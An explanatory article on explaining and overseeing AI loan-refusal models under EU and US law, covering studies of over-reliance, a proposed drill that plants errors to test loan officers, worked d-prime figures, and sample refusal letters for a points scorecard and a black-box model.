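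The standard may be less useful to banks and employers that buy their AI systems than to vendors. CEN intends it mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, not for any particular sector, so it is unlikely to specify how many errors a loan officer should catch.

The public enquiry on CEN's draft ended on 7 October 2026, and no result appears to have come out by early December. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing of 21 October lists the quality-management standard as the only one published and the rest as under development. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional rules under which a draft with a positive enquiry result can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If that happens here, the first published version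 could contain faults that commenters have already pointed out. Providers can meanwhile consult a guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### Do people catch more errors in a model they can read?

A readable model ought to make oversight easier, since the officer can see the calculation and notice when it makes no sense. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people. They estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone got the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

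The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, they judged twelve new ones. The last two were unusual because each had only one bedroom but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions for these two were much too high.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, although following them would have made them more accurate. People who saw a formula corrected the mistake on the three-bathroom apartment less than people who didn't, while the groups departed from the prediction for the two-bathroom apartment by similar amounts. A second experiment with 750 people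 and prices a tenth as high gave much the same results.

The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model's prediction, and those who could see its formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. The eight-fact formula also gave the worst results in a later analysis of the first two experiments, which is a reason to be cautious about long scorecards.

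The participants were online workers whose fee didn't depend on their accuracy, so trained officers might do better. The black-box groups got no explanation, so the experiments can't show whether a scorecard is better or worse than boosted trees with SHAP. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that an officer will find mistakes just because the points table is on her screen.

### Professionals with a discriminatory model

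Loan officers and recruiters may be more careful than online workers guessing prices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much of a loan they paid back. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones left them out. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned money according to how their chosen applicant had performed. Those with an AI system saw its grade for each applicant, and plus and minus signs for each fact,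 based on LIME. The researchers also told them whether the system used gender and nationality, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Professionals | Effect of gender | Effect of nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Women favoured | Germans favoured |
| Fair AI | 474 | Little or none | Germans favoured |
| Generic AI | 477 | Men favoured | Germans favoured |

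The professionals followed the two kinds of AI equally. The generic models favored men strongly enough to reverse the professionals' own preference for women, even though the on-screen explanation showed the discrimination with a minus sign beside "Female".

However, the professionals often didn't follow the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. The professionals were too sceptical, since they would have earned more by following either AI throughout, but the advice still pushed their choices towards discrimination. A bank that checked only how often its officers disagreed with the model would have seen frequent independent decisions and missed the discrimination.

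The experiment can't show whether the LIME explanations helped, because everyone who received AI advice saw them. The payments also discouraged people from correcting discrimination, since ignoring the generic AI's advice would on average have cost them money. That incentive may be fairly realistic, as 13 of the participants said in interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The European Commission (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

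Green reached a broader conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which reviews oversight policies and the evidence on whether people can do what the policies require. In Green's view, the vast majority of the research suggests that people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Worse, a rule requiring oversight can create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm. A bank, for example, can blame the officer who signed the refusal.

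Green's second argument is persuasive wherever nobody has tested the overseer, but the evidence behind his first argument doesn't show that oversight must always fail. In the apartment experiments, asking people for an estimate first and pointing out unusual cases both seemed to improve their corrections without any change to the model. How well people oversee a model depends partly on the process around them, which a bank can change.

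### When explanations reduce over-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a model's incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting its correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. People can do well with a highly accurate model just by accepting all its advice, but that doesn't show they could recognise a mistake.

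*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why researchers should report both appropriate reliance and how often people correctly override the AI when it is wrong. It found that explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice split into parts. But when the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one. That difference could easily be chance. Given the study's margin of error, the true figure with explanations could be anywhere from about 32% to 44%, so explanations may have done some harm or a little good.

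The overall gain therefore seems to have come mainly from people following correct advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people distinguish good advice from bad. The gain is real for a bank that wants consistent decisions, but it offers less to an applicant refused by mistake, because people still let six out of ten errors through.

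Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some earlier studies, under fairly consistent conditions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews that research and reports that an explanation alone doesn't reduce over-reliance and can increase it by making people trust the system more. An explanation can help if people have to engage with it, have something to gain from doing so, or find checking it easier than doing the task themselves. Confident or humanlike wording tends to increase over-reliance, which is a reason not to let a language model write persuasive summaries for the officer.

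Readable models are most likely to help with the last of these conditions. A loan officer can check "two missed payments: −20 points" against the payment records in a minute, much faster than she could assess the whole application. If an attribution instead assigns 15.7 percentage points of risk to missed payments, she can still check the records but not the calculation. Neither explanation helps her much if the error comes from something the model leaves out, such as employment status.

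*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce over-reliance into two groups. Some help people understand the system and its reliability, through explanations or statements of its confidence. Others encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's answer. A bank can combine the two by having the officer read the file and record a provisional view before showing her the score and the reasons for it. This takes longer, and she may become attached to her first answer, so the bank should test the procedure like any other change.

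### Testing the overseers

The Act requires effective oversight but doesn't describe a test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily cover such a requirement. A tester can run a model on old records, but staff in one branch may read the model's output carefully while staff in another barely look at the same screen. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a proposal to use "reliance drills" to monitor how much people depend on AI systems. A bank could run its own drill as follows.

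1. **Assign authority.** Name the officers who may override the model and the manager who may stop it. Write down that an officer needs nobody's approval to override, and give her a realistic amount of time for each file.
2. **Decide what counts as an error.** It must be something an officer could discover, such as a missed payment that was the bank's own mistake, an income figure that doesn't match the payslip, or an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. A borrower who unexpectedly repays is a poor test case, because nothing in the file would have told her.
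3. **Build the test files.** Take old applications, remove the names, and plant one error in some of them. Have two experienced people agree on the right answer for every file, including the ones without errors.
4. **Mix them into ordinary work.** Tell officers that test files exist, but not which ones they are. Spread them thinly, since officers who expect an error in every fifth file will probably look harder than usual. Make sure that no test result can reach a real applicant or credit record.
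5. **Count both kinds of mistake.** The catch rate is the share of planted errors that officers override or send back. The wrongful override rate is the share of sound recommendations that they reject.
6. **Change one thing and repeat the test** with new files.

The bank should also include pairs of files that are identical except for the applicant's sex or nationality, because a single catch rate would not show whether officers treat these groups differently. If officers override refusals for German applicants more often than for Italians with the same finances, they are adding discrimination that the model may not have had.

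The same method can help the bank choose between the two kinds of model. The bank can randomly assign officers to a scorecard with its points visible, boosted trees with attributions, or a score without reasons, then plant the same faults in all three sets of files. This would answer a question that the apartment experiments left open, at least for the bank's own staff.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank tests its officers with 250 recommended refusals, 50 of which contain a planted error. It tries three versions of the process in turn. The first is its current screen. The second adds a general warning that the model can be wrong. The third replaces the warning with a specific flag, which appears when the file contains contradictory information or the applicant is unlike those in the training data.

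| Process | Errors caught, out of 50 | Sound refusals overridden, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen | 20 (40%) | 8 (4%) |
| General warning | 30 (60%) | 21 (10.5%) |
| Specific flag | 35 (70%) | 10 (5%) |

If the bank had looked only at errors caught, the warning would seem a clear success. But it may simply have made officers more willing to override everything. Psychologists separate willingness from the ability to tell cases apart with a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

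$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{catch rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{wrongful override rate})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 4% becomes −1.75. For the current screen, $d'$ is −0.25 + 1.75 = 1.50. With the general warning, it is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.50, so the officers caught more errors but were no better at telling errors from correct outputs. With the specific flag, $d'$ rises to 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2.

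Errors will be rarer in ordinary work than in the test. If 50 out of every 1,000 recommended refusals contain an error that an officer could find, and she behaves as she did in the test, the results would be:

| Process | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound refusals overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| General warning | 30 | 20 | about 100 |
| Specific flag | 35 | 15 | about 48 |

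Compared with the current screen, the general warning corrects ten more errors but adds about 62 unjustified overrides. It is worthwhile only if the bank considers a missed error at least about six times as bad as an unjustified override. The flag corrects 15 more errors and adds only about ten overrides. Some applicants would repay the loan even though refusing them was sound, so not every unjustified override is a loss for the bank. But these overrides are unfair to other applicants with the same file who met a stricter officer.

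With 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and more if a few officers account for most of the misses. The improvement from 40% to 70% is too large to be luck alone, but the bank can't be sure that the flag (70%) catches more errors than the warning (60%). It also can't rank individual officers, because someone who caught two errors out of five might have been careless or had the hardest files.

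The bank's next change should depend on which errors people missed. If officers overlooked the bank's own mistakes in payment records, the screen could show the record beside the reason. If they noticed errors but didn't act, the cause is more likely to be workload, countersignatures or bonuses, and further training won't fix it. If officers override for good reasons that the model doesn't take into account, the bank should tell the provider, because the same gap probably affects other applicants. The bank should repeat the test whenever it replaces the model or redesigns the screen.

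Some errors may get through every version of the process, so the bank shouldn't count the officer as a safeguard against them. The bank could instead stop the model from scoring the kinds of applicant it handles badly, or let officers decide those cases without seeing a score.

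## Explaining one loan refusal by both routes

Suppose the applicant applies for a loan in January 2028. Her debts are 45% of her income, she has missed two payments and she has been in her job for one year. The bank's model is new, so the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to it, and a loan officer makes the final decision. Both the scorecard and the black-box model described earlier would lead to a refusal. The bank wants one letter that covers every right she has. BEUC recommends this so that people don't get contradictory information depending on which law they invoke.

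### The letter from the scorecard

> We have refused your loan application of 10 January 2028. A computer scorecard recommended the refusal. A loan officer then read your file. She was free to approve the loan, but she agreed with the scorecard and had no other reason to refuse. The scorecard used three facts about you. Everyone starts with 50 points and needs 20. You lost 20 points because you missed the payments due on 1 March and 1 April 2027, 15 because your debts equal 45% of your income, and 5 because you have been in your job for one year, which left you with 10. We would have approved the loan if your debts had been 40% of your income or less, or if you had missed only one payment. A longer time in your job would not have been enough by itself. The scorecard did not consider your savings or why you missed the payments. If a fact is wrong or we have overlooked something, you can call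 us on the number above. You can also give us your view, ask another member of staff to review the decision, or complain to the data protection authority.

An employee can take the reasons and both alternatives straight from the points table, but the sentence about the officer has to come from the officer's own record.

### The letter from the black-box model

> We have refused your loan application of 10 January 2028. A computer model estimated a 35% risk that you would not repay, and we normally refuse applications above 20%. A loan officer who was free to approve the loan then read your file. She agreed with the model's estimate and had no other reason to refuse. The model used three facts: your debts equal 45% of your income, you missed the payments due on 1 March and 1 April 2027, and you have been in your job for one year. We compared you with someone who has low debts, no missed payments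 and a long time in the job, for whom the model estimates a 5% risk. Your missed payments account for just over half of the difference, your debts for about two-fifths, and your short time in the job for the rest. These shares do not show what would happen if one fact changed, so we tested that separately. We would have approved the loan if your debts had been 32% of your income or less, or if you had missed only one payment. A longer time in your job would not have been enough by itself. The model did not use your savings or your reasons for missing the payments. If a fact is wrong or we have overlooked something, you can call us on the number above. You can also give us your view, ask for another member of staff to review the decision, or complain to the data protection authority.

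The shares come from the Shapley calculation in the earlier example, but the alternatives in the fifth paragraph required new runs of the model. In this invented case, the bank tried every whole percentage of debt from 45% down to zero. The estimated risk first came within the limit when debt was 32%, and stayed within it at every lower debt figure. With one missed payment instead of two, the estimated risk was 18%.

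Each debt target, 40% and 32%, is correct for its own model. If the bank changes models before she applies again, her target may change.

A bank might have a language model write this second letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a refused borrower in the German Credit data. The letter gave the loan's 48-month length as the main reason, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. It passed a check of its values, the direction of each effect and the ranking of the reasons. It also suggested that the borrower might ask for a smaller loan. Matching the SHAP values doesn't establish that a smaller loan would have been approved, so the bank would still have to test this on the model.

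### Whether she can understand and use either letter

Both letters could be accurate and still not help her. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 UK adults. Each person judged five fictional decisions, three of which were wrong, and earned money for correct answers. One group saw an overview of all the data available to the algorithm. Another saw the data the algorithm had used, with the importance and direction of each factor. A third saw the same information as the second, plus the exact decision rule. The table shows how many people in each group challenged the wrong decisions.

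| What was wrong | Data overview | Data and factors | Data, factors and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm had false data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| It relied too heavily on one fact | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| It ignored relevant facts | 51% | 36% | 31% |

People in every group were good at finding false data, which is a strong reason to print the actual figures and payment dates. But those who saw more of the algorithm's logic objected less often when that logic was poor. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is good. Still, those who saw the rule were slightly more confident than the data-overview group that they could challenge a wrong decision.

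This is awkward for the scorecard letter, which contains the exact rule, while the black-box letter is closer to the middle column. The effect may be a different size in real refusals. In the two cases of poor logic, the algorithm had rejected people earning £180,000 and £280,000, and participants were judging a stranger's application. A real applicant knows more about her own finances and has more reason to object. Still, the bank shouldn't assume that she will question the 15-point deduction just because she can see it. Both letters therefore list factors the model didn't use and invite her to raise them, although the experiment didn't test whether this helps.

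The sentence about the system's role also needs careful wording, because only 46% of people shown the data overview could identify the correct description of how the lender used the algorithm. The figure was 12 percentage points lower among those shown the rule.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found in a study of loan decisions that participants reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on features. Self-ratings can be misleading, as the confidence figures above suggest, but these still support giving her the reasons before the alternatives, even though giving only the alternatives would be simpler.

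Applicants may also read too much into an alternative. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a person who is told to raise her savings to a certain amount will probably assume three things:

- saving even more would also work
- the advice will still hold if other facts change while she is saving
- people in a similar position would get similar advice.

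None of these has to be true of a complex model. The proposed remedy is a card that sets out where the advice holds. In one example, a borrower would get the loan by saving 100 Deutschmarks, but only if he or she doesn't open a checking account. That odd condition comes from a decision tree, so readable models can have strange rules too, but someone at the bank can find them by reading the tree.

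Our applicant might take a year to reduce her debts and miss another payment in the meantime. With the scorecard, an employee can see that debts of 40% would have given her 25 points, and that a third missed payment would bring her back down to 15 if she still had less than two years in the job. To give the same warning with the black-box model, the bank has to run that combination too.

The bank can test both letters before it uses them. It could give each letter to a random half of a group of customers and include a missed payment that never happened in some copies. It could then count how many customers notice the error and how many can work out what debt level they would need for approval. Asking customers whether the letter was helpful would be a poor substitute, because more than 90% of people in every group in the experiment found the information helpful, including the groups that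 were worse at spotting poor logic.

### The audit

An examiner checking the scorecard letter needs the applicant's data, the points table and the officer's record, and can redo the sum in a minute. For the other letter, the examiner also needs the exact version of the model and the comparison applicant's data. The examiner can then reproduce the shares with eight predictions and check the alternatives with further runs. Each entry in the table gives the evidence the bank has, the extra work it must do, and what could cause a failure.

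| Duty | Scorecard | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider information (AI Act, Articles 11 and 13) | Has a points table covering the logic and every score. Needs test results, data records and known limits. Fails if other software rejects people first and the documents omit it. | Has a description of the method and a ranking of inputs. Needs a tested explanation tool and a list of cases where it is unreliable. Fails if the tests used an older model. |
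| Explanation to the person (AI Act, GDPR and credit directive) | Has reasons and alternatives from one sum. Needs the officer's reasons and plain wording. Fails if the bank sends only the table. | Has shares and tested alternatives. Needs the same, plus a record of the comparison and every run. Fails if the shares misrepresent the model. |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Has points on the officer's screen. Needs drills with planted errors. Fails if officers check only the arithmetic. | Has shares on the screen. Needs the same drills and training in what shares mean. Fails if officers read a share as the effect of changing a fact. |
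| OECD Principle 1.3 | Has a plain account of data, factors and logic. Needs a route for challenges. Fails if she can't understand the account. | Has the main factors and a tested alternative. Needs a plain account of the comparison. Fails if the bank calls an explanation infeasible without trying a simpler model. |
| NIST MEASURE 2.9 | Has a model that is its own explanation. Needs validation and a trial with readers. Fails if nobody tested its predictions. | Has tests of faithfulness and stability. Needs limits fixed in advance and new tests after retraining. Fails if the bank ignores poor results. |
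| US credit-refusal notice (Regulation B) | Has missed payments and debts as the principal reasons. Needs a fixed comparison. Fails if staff tick the nearest reason on a form. | Has the same two reasons. Needs validation of the method that picks them. Fails if the method leaves out a principal reason. |

The letters are only part of the evidence for the first row. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* reads Article 86 as requiring a short explanation of one decision, while the technical documentation must describe the whole model in detail before anyone uses it. The points table can be used for both the explanation and the documentation, but the applicant's shares describe only her case.

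US examiners have found lenders failing at the last row. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes inspections of car lenders, some using models with more than a thousand inputs. The lenders hadn't checked that their method of choosing reasons for refusal notices produced accurate results, and examiners told them to test and validate it. The number of lenders involved is unclear because the report uses the plural even for findings about one firm.

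In 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. The test concerned practices that are neutral on paper but disadvantage a protected group. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the duty to give accurate reasons remained after this change, as it had after the CFPB withdrew its circulars. They also show how an exactly calculated list of reasons could still serve an applicant poorly.

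Their case study is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. It compares the refused applicant with an approved one, divides the difference between their scores into Shapley shares, and reports the largest. In their example, higher scores are worse. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the score, but only when both are present. The other two problems each add to the score independently.

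| Problem | Shapley share | Fall in score if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other problems would help more. If the figure for her credit use were wrong, she would have no reason to check it.

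Ranking the problems by the right-hand column isn't a complete answer either. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, and she has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. The bank should therefore have someone review cases where the two columns disagree, though they can't disagree with a points scorecard. Our applicant's black-box letter also passes this check, since missed payments and debts rank first and second in both columns.

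Shanklin and colleagues recommend comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval line, because she wants to know why she fell short of it. This makes sense when the comparison is with an average of many borderline applicants, which is one of the methods in the US commentary, but it can be badly misleading when the comparison is with a single person. In the earlier example, the approved profile closest to the 20% limit has the same missed payments and short time in the job as hers, but low debts and a risk of 14%. Because the two profiles differ only in debts, the method would attribute the refusal entirely to debts, and the letter would leave out the missed payments. If the bank had recorded one of those missed payments by mistake, she might never find out.

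### Failures that either model allows

The best-documented failure is giving a customer no proper reasons. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a man with a good credit score and a high regular income. The algorithm applied criteria and rules set by the bank, according to NCPDP's *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, an account by Moldova's data protection authority. MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation*, a law firm note, reports that when the man asked why he had been refused, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. The bank should have told him the criteria for rejection and which data and factors had decided his case.

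Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine of €492,000 on a financial company whose software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company didn't adequately answer the customers' requests for reasons. The fine would have been higher, but the company cooperated and made considerable efforts to improve its process.

The Berlin case shows that a readable model doesn't by itself make a bank compliant. The bank had written the rules and still didn't tell the customer which of them had counted against him. Neither fine was for a faulty attribution, which is harder to detect than a missing reason because an examiner can see from the letter that reasons are missing but has to run the model to find false ones.

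Both routes fail in the same way when the input data is wrong. If the bank recorded the April payment as missed by mistake, the applicant should have had 20 points on the scorecard, or a risk of 18% from the black box, and either result would have got her the loan. Both letters would still accurately explain what the model did with the false record. Such errors can last a long time. Enforcement Tracker's *Credit agency* summarises a 2022 Berlin case in which an agency stored 27 false addresses and 13 false dates of birth for one person for more than two years. The agency corrected them only after the person asked to see the data. Our applicant can check the payment dates in the letters against her bank statements.

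The officer may also leave some of her own reasons out of the record. Suppose she privately doubted that the applicant's employer would survive the year, but wrote down only that she agreed with the score. The statement that the bank would have lent to someone with lower debts is then false, however carefully the bank tested the model, because the officer might have refused anyway. Software can require her to record whether she relied on anything else before she closes the file. An examiner can look for refusals where the score was good enough for approval, since the score can't explain those. But when the score also supports refusal, the examiner can't detect an unrecorded reason from the file and may have to interview her.

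Both explanations are incomplete if the model uses a score bought from a credit agency. If the scorecard had a fourth line that deducted 15 points for an agency score below 450, anyone could apply it, but nobody at the bank could tell the applicant why her agency score was 412. The scorecard would no longer be fully interpretable, even though its table would still look simple.

US law doesn't let a lender fill this gap by copying the agency's explanation. A lender that uses a credit score to refuse someone must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit inquiries are among them. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy the separate duty to give reasons for the refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which quotes the commentary, is no longer in force, but the commentary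 is.

In Germany, the agency itself may have to pay damages. A Bremen court awarded €1,000 to a man who couldn't get a rental contract or insurance because of his automated SCHUFA score, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. That is a small sum for one person, but such awards could add up for an agency that scores millions of people. Before relying on a bought score, a bank should ask the agency to explain a few real refusals and check whether the answers are enough to write either letter.
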